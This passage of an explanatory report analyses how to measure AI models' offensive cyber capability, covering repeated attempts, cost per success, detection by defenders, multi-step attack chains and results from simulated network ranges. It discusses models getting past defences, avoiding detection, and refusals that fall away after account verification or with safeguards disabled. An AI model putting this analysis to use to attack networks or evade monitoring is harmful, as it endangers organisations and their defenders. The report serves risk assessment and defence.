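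They also found that average success rates became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly any steadier over the next five. Five attempts can still be too few to estimate pass@k. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task would fail all five about 77% of the time, and the evaluator would record the task as unsolved.

Other failures came from the test itself. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task on all ten attempts. In the run the researchers show, the agent tried to download a file but the test machine couldn't look up the address, although the file opened normally in a web browser.

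A search for typical error messages found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. An error message doesn't prove that the error caused the failure, and Seah and colleagues say the tasks could still be solved in other ways. They recommend checking that every task could be solved, and considering whether to exclude tasks where such errors repeatedly cause failures.

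Shared causes can make a laboratory pass@k either too low or too high. A broken download in the test environment hinders every attempt but wouldn't affect a real attacker, so the score understates the danger. If a real target has a defence that the test lacks, every attempt on the target may fail for that reason, and the score then overstates the danger. Refusals by the model's provider are another shared cause in CWE-bench, which counts them as failed attempts. If a safety filter blocks a task every time, four attempts are no better than one, and the model's ability on that task remains unknown.

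### Why variety between attempts matters

Repeating an attempt helps more if the model tries something different each time. A model that always gives the same answer to a given task and is right on 30% of tasks would have a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 30%. A second model that varies its answers, with an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt at any task, would have a pass@1 of only 20% but a pass@10 of 89%.

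The temperature setting involves a similar trade-off. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produced more varied programs, and only one of them had to work for a success under pass@100.

More variety isn't always better. In the joint testing exercise, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 led one model to issue 142% more distinct commands, but its average score fell by 39%. Because that score averages single attempts, it can fall even if pass@10 rises. But randomness can also lead a model to try more commands without making progress, and Seah and colleagues found that attempts with many redundant commands tended to score very low.

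Wei and colleagues found that longer additional training improved a model's pass@1 on its practice tasks but lowered its pass@k at larger k, because its solutions had become more alike. A developer who compared only pass@1 before and after such training would conclude that the model had become more capable, even though it might have become less useful to an attacker with many attempts.

Using different models also adds variety. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed, and GPT-6 Astra passed 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never passed. The three models with the highest pass@1 together passed 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, compared with 198 for the best single model. Part of that gain may come from having twelve attempts instead of four, since Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not give one model twelve attempts for comparison. Still, pass@k for one model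 may understate what an attacker with access to several could do.

Starting a new attempt is more useful than extending an existing one, because the model may try a different approach. In the joint exercise, one model repeated exactly the same action at least three times in a row in 29% of its attempts, and the other did so in 12%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Wei and colleagues saw similar repetition when they allowed more rounds of commands.

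### What a small budget can add

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on attack tasks. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model, on three collections of capture-the-flag tasks: NYU CTF, Cybench and InterCode, whose tasks come from a competition for high-school students. The model made 12 attempts at each task, with up to 20 rounds of commands per attempt, and the researchers used Chen and colleagues' formula to calculate pass@k for k up to 10. More attempts raised the score significantly, but with diminishing returns.

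Wei and colleagues relate this pattern to the curve exp(a·k^(−b)) from Brown and colleagues but give no fitted values of their own. They write that b is typically negative, which must be a slip, since the curve rises with k only if b is positive.

They then tested how much an attacker could improve the agent with 8 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, or the equivalent, which cost less than $36. On 36 InterCode tasks kept aside for testing, the agent started with a pass@1 of 0.58. The budget could raise this by more than 40% relative to the starting score, to a success rate above 0.81. They compared several ways to spend the budget, so this improvement doesn't measure the effect of repetition alone.

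The agent did better when each new attempt could draw on what had gone wrong in earlier ones than when it simply started over, even though the budget then allowed fewer than half as many attempts. This is probably closer to how a persistent attacker would behave, since a person who has watched an attempt fail is unlikely to keep repeating it unchanged.

Such attempts are no longer independent, because what happens in one affects the next. Neither the simple formula nor Chen and colleagues' estimate applies to them, so Wei and colleagues counted the tasks that the agent solved within a given number of attempts. Pass@10 from ten fresh starts is therefore not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve in ten attempts. Nor does pass@k limit what a model could do after further training, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out.

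The Qwen model dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so neither the 0.58 nor the 40% should be applied to them. A model that already solves 88% of a set of tasks cannot make a relative gain of 40%. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism, which doesn't depend on that particular model. When an attacker can reset the target and recognise success, even a few retries can add a lot to a moderate success rate.

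Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped. This is sensible, but evaluators can easily mistake a slowly rising score for one that has stopped. On the illustrative curve through Brown and colleagues' results, going from 100 to 110 attempts adds less than one percentage point. If the curve continued to hold, going on to 1,000 attempts would add 15 percentage points.

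## What repeated attempts cost

Even when an attacker can reset the target and nobody notices the failures, each attempt still costs money. The expected cost per success is the average amount an attacker would spend to get one success. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so:

expected cost per success = c / p

Evaluators estimate the expected cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeeded. Irregular, which proposed the metric for AI evaluations, gives the example of a model that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 per run. The expected cost per success is $100, which many attackers could easily afford, so the low success rate does not mean the model is harmless.

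### Two worked cases

Irregular calculated the metric for a leading model on two of its own challenges. One involved a program that misused a cryptographic scheme. The other involved lateral movement (getting from one machine to others in the same network) and exploiting a flaw that was already public.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
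|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more than twice as often on the network task as on the cryptography task, but each success cost about four times as much because the runs were much more expensive. They were more expensive partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per run, compared with only 100 on the cryptography task.

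Successful runs cost less than the average run because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run may continue to the limit. Judging by the figures for the network task, a failed run cost about $42 on average, nearly six times as much as a successful one. An attacker would pay for about 23 failures per success, which would account for all but $7 of the $965.

The $965 also depends on how long the evaluator lets failing runs continue. Since successful runs cost $7.15 on average, at least half of them cost less than twice that, or $14.30. A limit of $14.30 per run would therefore reduce the success rate by at most half, and the expected cost per success would be at most about $690.

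The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular measured this effect on difficult tasks from their private tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that as the limit on each attempt increased, the cost per success first fell, because more attempts succeeded, and then rose. AISI attributes the later rise to extra steps that only prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error or can't solve the problem. It recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits to avoid overestimating it.

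The token limit with the highest success rate per attempt may not require the fewest tokens per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, a success would take 40 million tokens on average under the lower limit and 167 million under the higher one. But a low limit can also prevent a model from solving some tasks at all. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

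### What the average hides

An attacker who pays for the expected number of attempts may still fail every time. For the cryptography task, that number is 59, which gives about a 64% chance of at least one success. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 175 attempts and $667.

| Chance of at least one success | Cryptography task | Network task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 runs, $156 | 17 runs, $683 |
| 64% | 59 runs, $225 | 24 runs, $964 |
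| 95% | 175 runs, $667 | 71 runs, $2,853 |
| 99% | 269 runs, $1,025 | 109 runs, $4,380 |

At any low success rate, an attacker needs a budget of about three times the expected cost per success to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 4.6 times for a 99% chance. Most would spend less than their budget because they would stop after the first success. An attacker with a budget for 175 runs at the cryptography task would spend about $213 on average.

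The table assumes independent attempts, so a bigger budget may help much less if the failures have a common cause.

The expected cost is also uncertain when it is estimated from only a few successes. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but four successes in 96 runs would give a rate of about 4.16%. The 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of the uncertainty from limited data, would be about 1.1% to 10.3%. At $40.18 per run, the expected cost would be between about $390 and $3,500 per success.

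### Reading low scores and unsolved tasks

Raising the success rate from 0% to 1% changes the cost of a success far more than raising it from 50% to 51%. At a true success rate of 0%, no amount of money is enough, while at 1% a success costs on average 100 times as much as an attempt. Going from 50% to 51% reduces the cost per success by only about 2%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, similarly notes that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

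A measured success rate of 0% doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to state how much they spent on an unsolved task before giving up, including spending on tools and human help, because a task left unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if none of n attempts succeeds, and n is at least a few dozen, the true success rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. The expected cost per success is then probably more than a third of the money spent. That means it is probably above $3,300 after $10,000 of failed attempts, but only probably above 67 cents after $2 of them. From the $2 test, an assessor can learn almost nothing about whether an attacker could afford a success.

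### Cheaper models with lower success rates

A model that fails more often can still cost less per success. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on Cybench's 39 capture-the-flag tasks, with three attempts per task. For most models, they stopped each attempt at $2.10. They also calculated what DeepSeek V4 Flash would have scored with an $0.80 limit by counting any attempt that cost more as a failure.

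| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $1.06 |

The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of successful attempts. Kassianik and colleagues report figures about three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of tasks solved in an average round. The ranking is the same either way. With the lower limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed about four times as often as GPT-5.5 but cost about 11% less per success. It also cost about a third as much per success as Claude Opus 4.8, which had almost the same success rate.

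The cost per success can be misleading without the success rate. In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. Refusals cost almost nothing, so the total was only $1.55, or about 14 cents per success, the lowest of any model. An attacker who paid for more attempts would probably have got more refusals on the same tasks. In a later test, after the account had passed an OpenAI verification check, the model's success rate was 87.2%, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed too.

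### Published costs

Developers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card, which usually includes success rates but little or nothing about cost. Irregular lists some exceptions, including the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives the average cost of all attempts and of successful attempts on one benchmark.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model released in December 2025, reports an average cost per success of $10.80 for challenges in finding and exploiting flaws (with an average success rate of 83%), $3.70 for simulated network attacks (100%) and $12.90 for avoiding detection (73%). These costs cover only the challenges the model solved, so including the money spent on unsolved ones would raise the averages. They also assume the same prices as for GPT-5.

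Irregular sells evaluations and promotes this metric, so costs measured by the developers themselves would be better evidence. But the figures in OpenAI's card come from Irregular's tests, so they aren't an independent check. AISI's own tests are a partial check. With a limit of 50 million tokens, its attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In the same study, Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The two organisations broadly agree on what an attempt costs, though AISI gives no dollar figure for a success.

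Reporting has been inconsistent since then. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 gives success rates from Irregular's tests but no costs. Its card for GPT-5.5 gives no dollar amounts, but reports that the cost per success on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, fell by a factor of 2.7 compared with GPT-5.4. The average success rate rose from 9% to 26%, which would by itself cut the cost per success by a factor of about 2.9 if the cost per attempt stayed the same. Most or all of the saving therefore probably came from greater reliability.

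In *Offense at Scale*, Irregular expects the cost of a successful attack to fall as models improve. However, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more capable than GPT-5.5 but had a similar or slightly higher cost per success.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra were "substantially less expensive" than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, which is included in the cost per success. In the network task, a successful run cost less than 1% of the cost per success. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded much more often, so its cost per success probably fell too, but Irregular doesn't publish a figure.

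### What the figures leave out

Any dollar figure goes out of date as prices change. Irregular warns that a task costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts as well. A price cut can matter as much as an increase in skill. If a model becomes 100 times cheaper to run, an attack that cost $100,000 would cost $1,000, and many more attackers could afford it even with the same success rate.

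Attackers also have set-up costs, which the metric does not include. Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 building a scaffold for the cryptography task. The first success then costs $5,224 on average, but the average over 100 successes is $274 each. Irregular notes that a sophisticated attacker may have lower running costs than the evaluator, while an unskilled one may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's set-up. It recommends allowing a margin for attackers with better agents than the ones tested.

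Human labour can cost more than the model. If a person earning $60 an hour spent ten minutes checking each result of the cryptography task, every attempt would cost another $10, and the expected cost per success would rise from $224 to about $812. An automatic check would avoid nearly all of this expense.

Test environments without real defences can make the cost per success look too low. A defence that halves the success rate doubles the cost per success if each attempt costs the same. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and hardware with their normal protections and no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19 of its 197 challenges, although it solved all 22 medium and hard tasks in Irregular's older set at least once. The few dollars per success reported for GPT-5.2 on the older kind of task therefore can't be assumed to apply to real products.

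Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a task as practically solved if the cost per success is manageable. That standard is reasonable for the cryptography task if the attacker can work on a copy. But lateral movement normally happens inside a live network, and an attacker who gets only one attempt there has about a 4% chance of success, however much money they have.

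## When a failed attempt ends the attack, or every step must work

An attacker on a live system can often fail more than once, but can't tell in advance which failure will end the attack. Defenders may overlook ten failed attempts and act on the eleventh, so the attacker has to succeed before then. Most intrusions also take many steps, and an attacker who completes 31 of 32 may gain nothing.

### Succeeding before a failure ends the attack

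Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the attack, for example because defenders notice it and shut the attacker out. Each attempt then has three possible results. It succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the attack with probability (1 − p)d, or fails harmlessly with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). After a harmless failure, the attacker is back at the start, with the same chance of eventual success as before. If S is that chance:

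S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Harmless failures only delay the result, so the chance of eventual success, S, depends only on how likely an attempt is to succeed relative to how likely it is to fail in a way that ends the attack. For a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts (p = 2%), S is 67% if one failure in a hundred is fatal, 17% if one in ten is, and 2% if every failure is.

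An assessor who has an estimate of d can rearrange the formula to find the success rate that would make a model dangerous:

p = Sd / (1 − S + Sd)

| Chance that a failure ends the attack (d) | p needed for S = 50% | For S = 90% | For S = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

The table runs from nearly unlimited retries in the top row to a single attempt in the bottom row. When d is small, p has to be about as large as d for an even chance of success. In the 90% column, the required success rate changes most at low values of d. It rises from 8% to 47% as d goes from 1% to 10%, but by only 8 percentage points as d goes from 50% to 100%. Modest improvements in detection can therefore help a badly monitored network more than near-perfect detection can help a well-monitored one.

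The formula is simpler when written in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

S / (1 − S) = [p / (1 − p)] / d

Halving d doubles the odds of eventual success, and so does doubling the odds of success on each attempt. A test that measures only p therefore leaves out d, which matters just as much.

### When the risk changes or is unknown

The formula assumes that p and d stay the same and that the attacker can continue indefinitely. A limit on attempts lowers the chance of success. With p = 2% and d = 1%, an attacker who stops after 50 attempts succeeds 52% of the time. The chance would be 67% with no limit on attempts, or 64% with 50 attempts and no risk of detection.

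In practice, d probably rises as failures accumulate, and p can change too. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on progress a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. An attempt that fails overall can therefore make the target easier for the next one.

Assessors will rarely know d for a particular target, and using an average can be misleading. Suppose a model has p = 10%, and half the possible targets have d = 1% and the other half d = 50%. The model would eventually get into 92% of the first group and 18% of the second, or 55% overall. Putting the average d of 25.5% into the formula gives only 30%. The assessor should calculate S for each kind of target and then average the results.

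The probability d differs from the chance that a security product raises an alert, because an alert can end an attack only if staff read it and handle it properly.

### Chains of steps

If an attack has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of completing them all is q^n.

Long chains require very reliable steps. With 32 steps, each has to succeed about 97.9% of the time for a 50% chance of completing the chain, and about 99.7% of the time for a 90% chance. A model that succeeds at 70% of steps would complete the chain about once in 90,000 runs.

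This calculation assumes that one failed attempt ends the run, but an agent can often read the error message and try something else. If a model with q = 70% gets up to three attempts at each step, it fails a step only when all three fail, which happens 2.7% of the time. Its chance of completing the 32-step chain is 0.973^32, or about 42%.

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
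|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 5% | 42% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |

Recovery can therefore matter more than accuracy. Improving the model from 70% to 90% per try, without retries, raises its chance of completing the chain to only 3%. Keeping its accuracy at 70% but allowing two retries per step raises that chance to 42%.

On a monitored network, however, recovering from mistakes is risky because each mistake can alert defenders. A model with q = 70% and unlimited tries makes about 14 mistakes on average in completing 32 steps. The campaign formula gives its chance of getting past each step before a mistake ends the attack, and raising that to the power of 32 gives its chance of completing the whole chain. That chance is 87% if each mistake has a 1% chance of ending the attack, 51% at 5%, 26% at 10% and 0.2% at 50%.

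Which of two models is more dangerous can therefore depend on the defences. Suppose a second model succeeds at 97% of steps but never recovers from a mistake. It completes the chain 38% of the time, whether or not the network is defended. The first model is more dangerous if d is below about 7%, and the second if d is higher. On a test network without defenders, the first model would complete every run given enough time, and evaluators would rank it far ahead.

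### Why real steps don't follow the simple formula

The steps in a real attack differ in difficulty, and one hard step can limit the success rate of the whole chain. If 31 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and the last succeeds 20% of the time, the average success rate per step is 97.4%. A chain of 32 equal steps with that average would succeed 43% of the time, but this one succeeds only 19% of the time. Making the 31 easy steps perfect would raise that by less than one percentage point.

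Success at one step can also make success at the others more likely. Suppose that in half of all runs the model interprets the network correctly and succeeds at 99.5% of steps, while in the other half it gets something wrong and succeeds at 90%. It completes 44% of runs overall. Raising the average step rate of 94.75% to the 32nd power gives 18%, so the simple formula would understate the danger.

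Recovery works only if the agent notices that something has gone wrong. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to break into a company's internal wiki, find login details there, use them to read some source code and then exploit a flaw in that code. Agents got into the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. No command returned an error that could have prompted them to try again.

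The number of steps also depends on the route. A test built around one planned chain may stop a model at a step that a real attacker could go around. If a network has two independent routes and the model has a 30% chance of completing each, it has a 51% chance of completing at least one. But on a live network, a failure on the first route might alert defenders before the attacker tries the second.

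### Results on "The Last Ones"

The AI Security Institute's range "The Last Ones" tests a model on a long chain of this kind. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps across four sections of it. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

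By May, the AI Security Institute had tested a newer checkpoint, a version from later in the same model's development. It completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to give exact rates, so the real improvement between the two checkpoints could be considerably smaller or larger.

A small improvement at each step could explain such a jump. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would imply that the model had a 96.3% chance of getting past each one, including any retries within the run. A 60% completion rate would imply a 98.4% chance. Completion rates on long chains can therefore rise quickly once a model is fairly reliable at each step.

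The average number of steps completed suggests that some steps were harder than others. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April, so the seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally hard and each run had a 30% chance of completing them all, the incomplete runs would have averaged about 12. A few hard steps in the second half of the chain could explain the higher average, but with only seven incomplete runs, it may be chance.

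Another result fits the idea of a few hard steps. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the model may have lacked either the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. An attacker might make up for a missing skill with one tool or piece of advice, but a model that loses track of its plan would need help throughout.

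One difficult part can even hide how well a model would do at everything after it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result was little evidence of how well it could attack the industrial part. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

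Cheap models don't necessarily solve this problem. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was already behind the best of its time, and the extra runs are useful only if some of them get past the point where the others stop.

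Performance improved with more tokens and was still improving at the 100-million limit. Extra tokens give a model more chances to recover from failed attempts, and it could do so without penalty because the range had no defenders, so d was effectively zero. The institute concludes that Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the tests don't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

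### A hardened network without defenders

The institute has since built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, "Zero Energy". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and the designers planted no route to it.

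Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. As on "The Last Ones", a modest gain in reliability at each step could produce this abrupt change.

Several conditions made the test easier than the institute intended, or easier than attacking a real network might be. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off too. But the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling"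 for what the models can do, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

The most important omission for estimating d is human defenders. Automatic protection can lower p by blocking an action, but no staff investigated alerts or shut the intruder out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warns that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he adds that defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time.

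GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took little more than five. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. If defenders had a 5% chance in each hour of finding and removing an intruder, a run of 15.4 hours would finish undisturbed 45% of the time, and one of 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. The two models have almost identical scores on Zero Energy but could differ greatly against such defenders. The 5% is illustrative, since a range without a security team can't provide an estimate.

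### Tests with active defenders

Adding defenders to the same network gives more direct evidence. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an attacking AI agent on several simulated networks, first alone and then against AI agents that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded. The table shows the defenders' best results on four networks.

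| Network | Attacker alone | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Small test network, 6 machines | All flags captured | None |
| Larger test network, 30 machines | All flags captured | None |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 machines taken over | None |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken over | 45% fewer, and progress three times slower |

These effects are large, but they don't give a value for d, because the defenders also repaired weaknesses. Initial repairs on the test networks took as little as three minutes. Repairing a weakness lowers p, possibly to zero, in which case the attacker would fail even if nobody noticed the attempt. Separating the effects of repairs and response would require testing each without the other.

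The enterprise scenario also shows that detection alone doesn't always stop an attack. When a smaller model acted as the defender, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model had. But it didn't replace passwords that the attacker could use, and it locked itself out of the network. The attacker still took control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The defenders had favourable conditions. They started at the same time as the attacker, and in one arrangement a single agent had full control of every machine, which few real organisations would allow. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, which supplies simulated networks to governments and businesses, and both companies have an interest in the subject. An independent replication would therefore be valuable, especially with newer models.

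Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges of this kind will remain difficult as AI improves, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. This is reasonable for a benchmark. In a risk assessment, however, d depends partly on which model the defender uses, and an organisation that uses none does not benefit from better defensive AI.

The ranges in *AgentCyberRange* are closer to networks with ordinary defences. Some contain antivirus software, honeypots (decoy systems that reveal intruders) or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Across all eight ranges, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. It completed 43.9% at least once in three attempts, compared with the 68% expected if all tasks were equally hard.

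Liu and colleagues found that agents recovered well when antivirus software blocked them but repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The agents also spent many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit. They behaved like the model in the earlier example that makes many mistakes and recovers from them. The score counts the machines an agent gets into, so setting off a honeypot doesn't directly lower it, although a real defender might have ended the attack there.

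Evaluators could learn more about d from logs they already collect. In September 2026, The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* described a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen sent several models into a defended network, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The firm scored their progress from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, not the models' claims. Records like these could also show how often a failed action raised an alert, and experienced defenders could judge how many of those alerts would have led them to remove the intruder.

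A model can get better at attacking without getting better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the short simulated network attacks and all the vulnerability tasks, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that test avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. These scores aren't values of d, because they come from separate exercises with their own rules, but they suggest that p can rise while d hardly changes. If so, a new model would increase the danger more for poorly monitored targets than for well-monitored ones.

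Exploits written by humans can fail too, so their reliability would be a useful benchmark for AI attackers. Liu and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-5.5 to break into the same service. It failed using Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made attack tools, and succeeded with an exploit it wrote itself. This single case doesn't establish a failure rate for human-written exploits, and the model may have used Metasploit incorrectly. But if skilled humans with established tools also fall short of 100% reliability, that is the wrong standard for an AI attacker.

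### "One success" and "all defences"

Two common sayings about cyberattacks seem to contradict each other. One is that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attack. The other is that attackers must get through all the defences, while defenders need to catch them only once. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists the first among nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and the second among nine that defenders do, but he doesn't try to settle which side is ahead.

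Within a single campaign, an attacker may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a system that looks for unusual activity, and a mistake at any of them could end the campaign. But an attacker who can run many campaigns may need only one to succeed. If each campaign has a 5% chance of success and the attacker can run them independently against 50 similar organisations, the chance of at least one success is 92%. Against one organisation that shuts the attacker out after the first failure, the chance is still 5%.

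Some attacks require very few steps. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read other users' private information from exposed servers. Those servers had to be open to the public, so attackers had few other defences to overcome. In such cases an attacker may have to overcome only one defence, and the calculation for repeated attempts at a single step then applies to the whole attack.

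The first saying also assumes that failures don't make later campaigns harder. Lohn notes that more attempts give defenders more chances to discover the attacker, trace the attack to its source and disrupt the equipment behind it. The campaigns against the 50 organisations would then no longer be independent, because one discovery could end them all. If every failed campaign had a 10% chance of ending the whole operation, the attacker's chance of at least one success would fall from 92% to about 34% under the campaign formula.

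Lohn also considers whether a weaker AI attacker could beat a stronger AI defender. Suppose the defender finds and blocks a million methods of attack, while the attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the defender had a 99.9% chance of blocking each of the thousand, independently of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one still worked. But if the stronger system finds everything that the weaker one finds, none of the thousand would work. The advantage of needing only one success depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. That advantage also shrinks if a campaign requires several unblocked methods, or if trying blocked ones reveals the attacker.

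Defenders can't make d as high as they like because their own systems have to keep running. Wiping a computer or disconnecting a server after every suspicious event would stop many attacks, but it would also disrupt legitimate work. Lohn suggests that organisations could delay risky actions, such as large file transfers, until a person approves them. The delay slows attackers and gives defenders more time, but it also reduces productivity to some extent. An organisation's d will depend partly on how much lost productivity it accepts.

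The attacker's goal can change the balance again. If an attack must succeed before a certain date, defenders may only need to delay it. If the aim is to spy on a network for months, one successful intrusion is not enough, because the attacker must avoid discovery throughout or break in again after each removal. An intruder with a 1% chance of being discovered each day would remain unnoticed for 90 days only about 40% of the time.

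## Measuring performance as a success rate

The calculations for repeated attempts, cost and detection all start from p, a model's success rate per attempt. The measured value of p depends on the test conditions.

### What evaluators have to fix in advance

For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag challenges. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, the independent researcher Galip Erdem had four models each attack the same practice machine 100 times. The table compares the conditions of the two tests.

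| Condition | Rodriguez and colleagues | Erdem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recover a hidden flag | Exploit three weak services |
| Check | The flag appears in a command, its output or the model's text | The output of the attack tools shows that each service was open |
| Starting information | The goal, the environment and how to use the tools | The target's address, suggested tools and the order of stages |
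| Tools | A command line | A command line, with some dangerous commands blocked |
| Limit | 30 commands | 25 turns, up to five minutes per command |
| Runs | 1,270 in total | 100 per model |

Changing the check can change which model looks best. One of Erdem's services was a file server, and its check required only a listing that showed a file of passwords. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed all three checks in 85 runs, more than any other model, but it read the passwords in only 2. If success had required reading them, Gemini would have scored at most 2% and GPT-4o-mini at least 8%. Rodriguez and colleagues' check was also lenient, because a model could pass by printing a long file that contained the flag, even if it never identified the flag.

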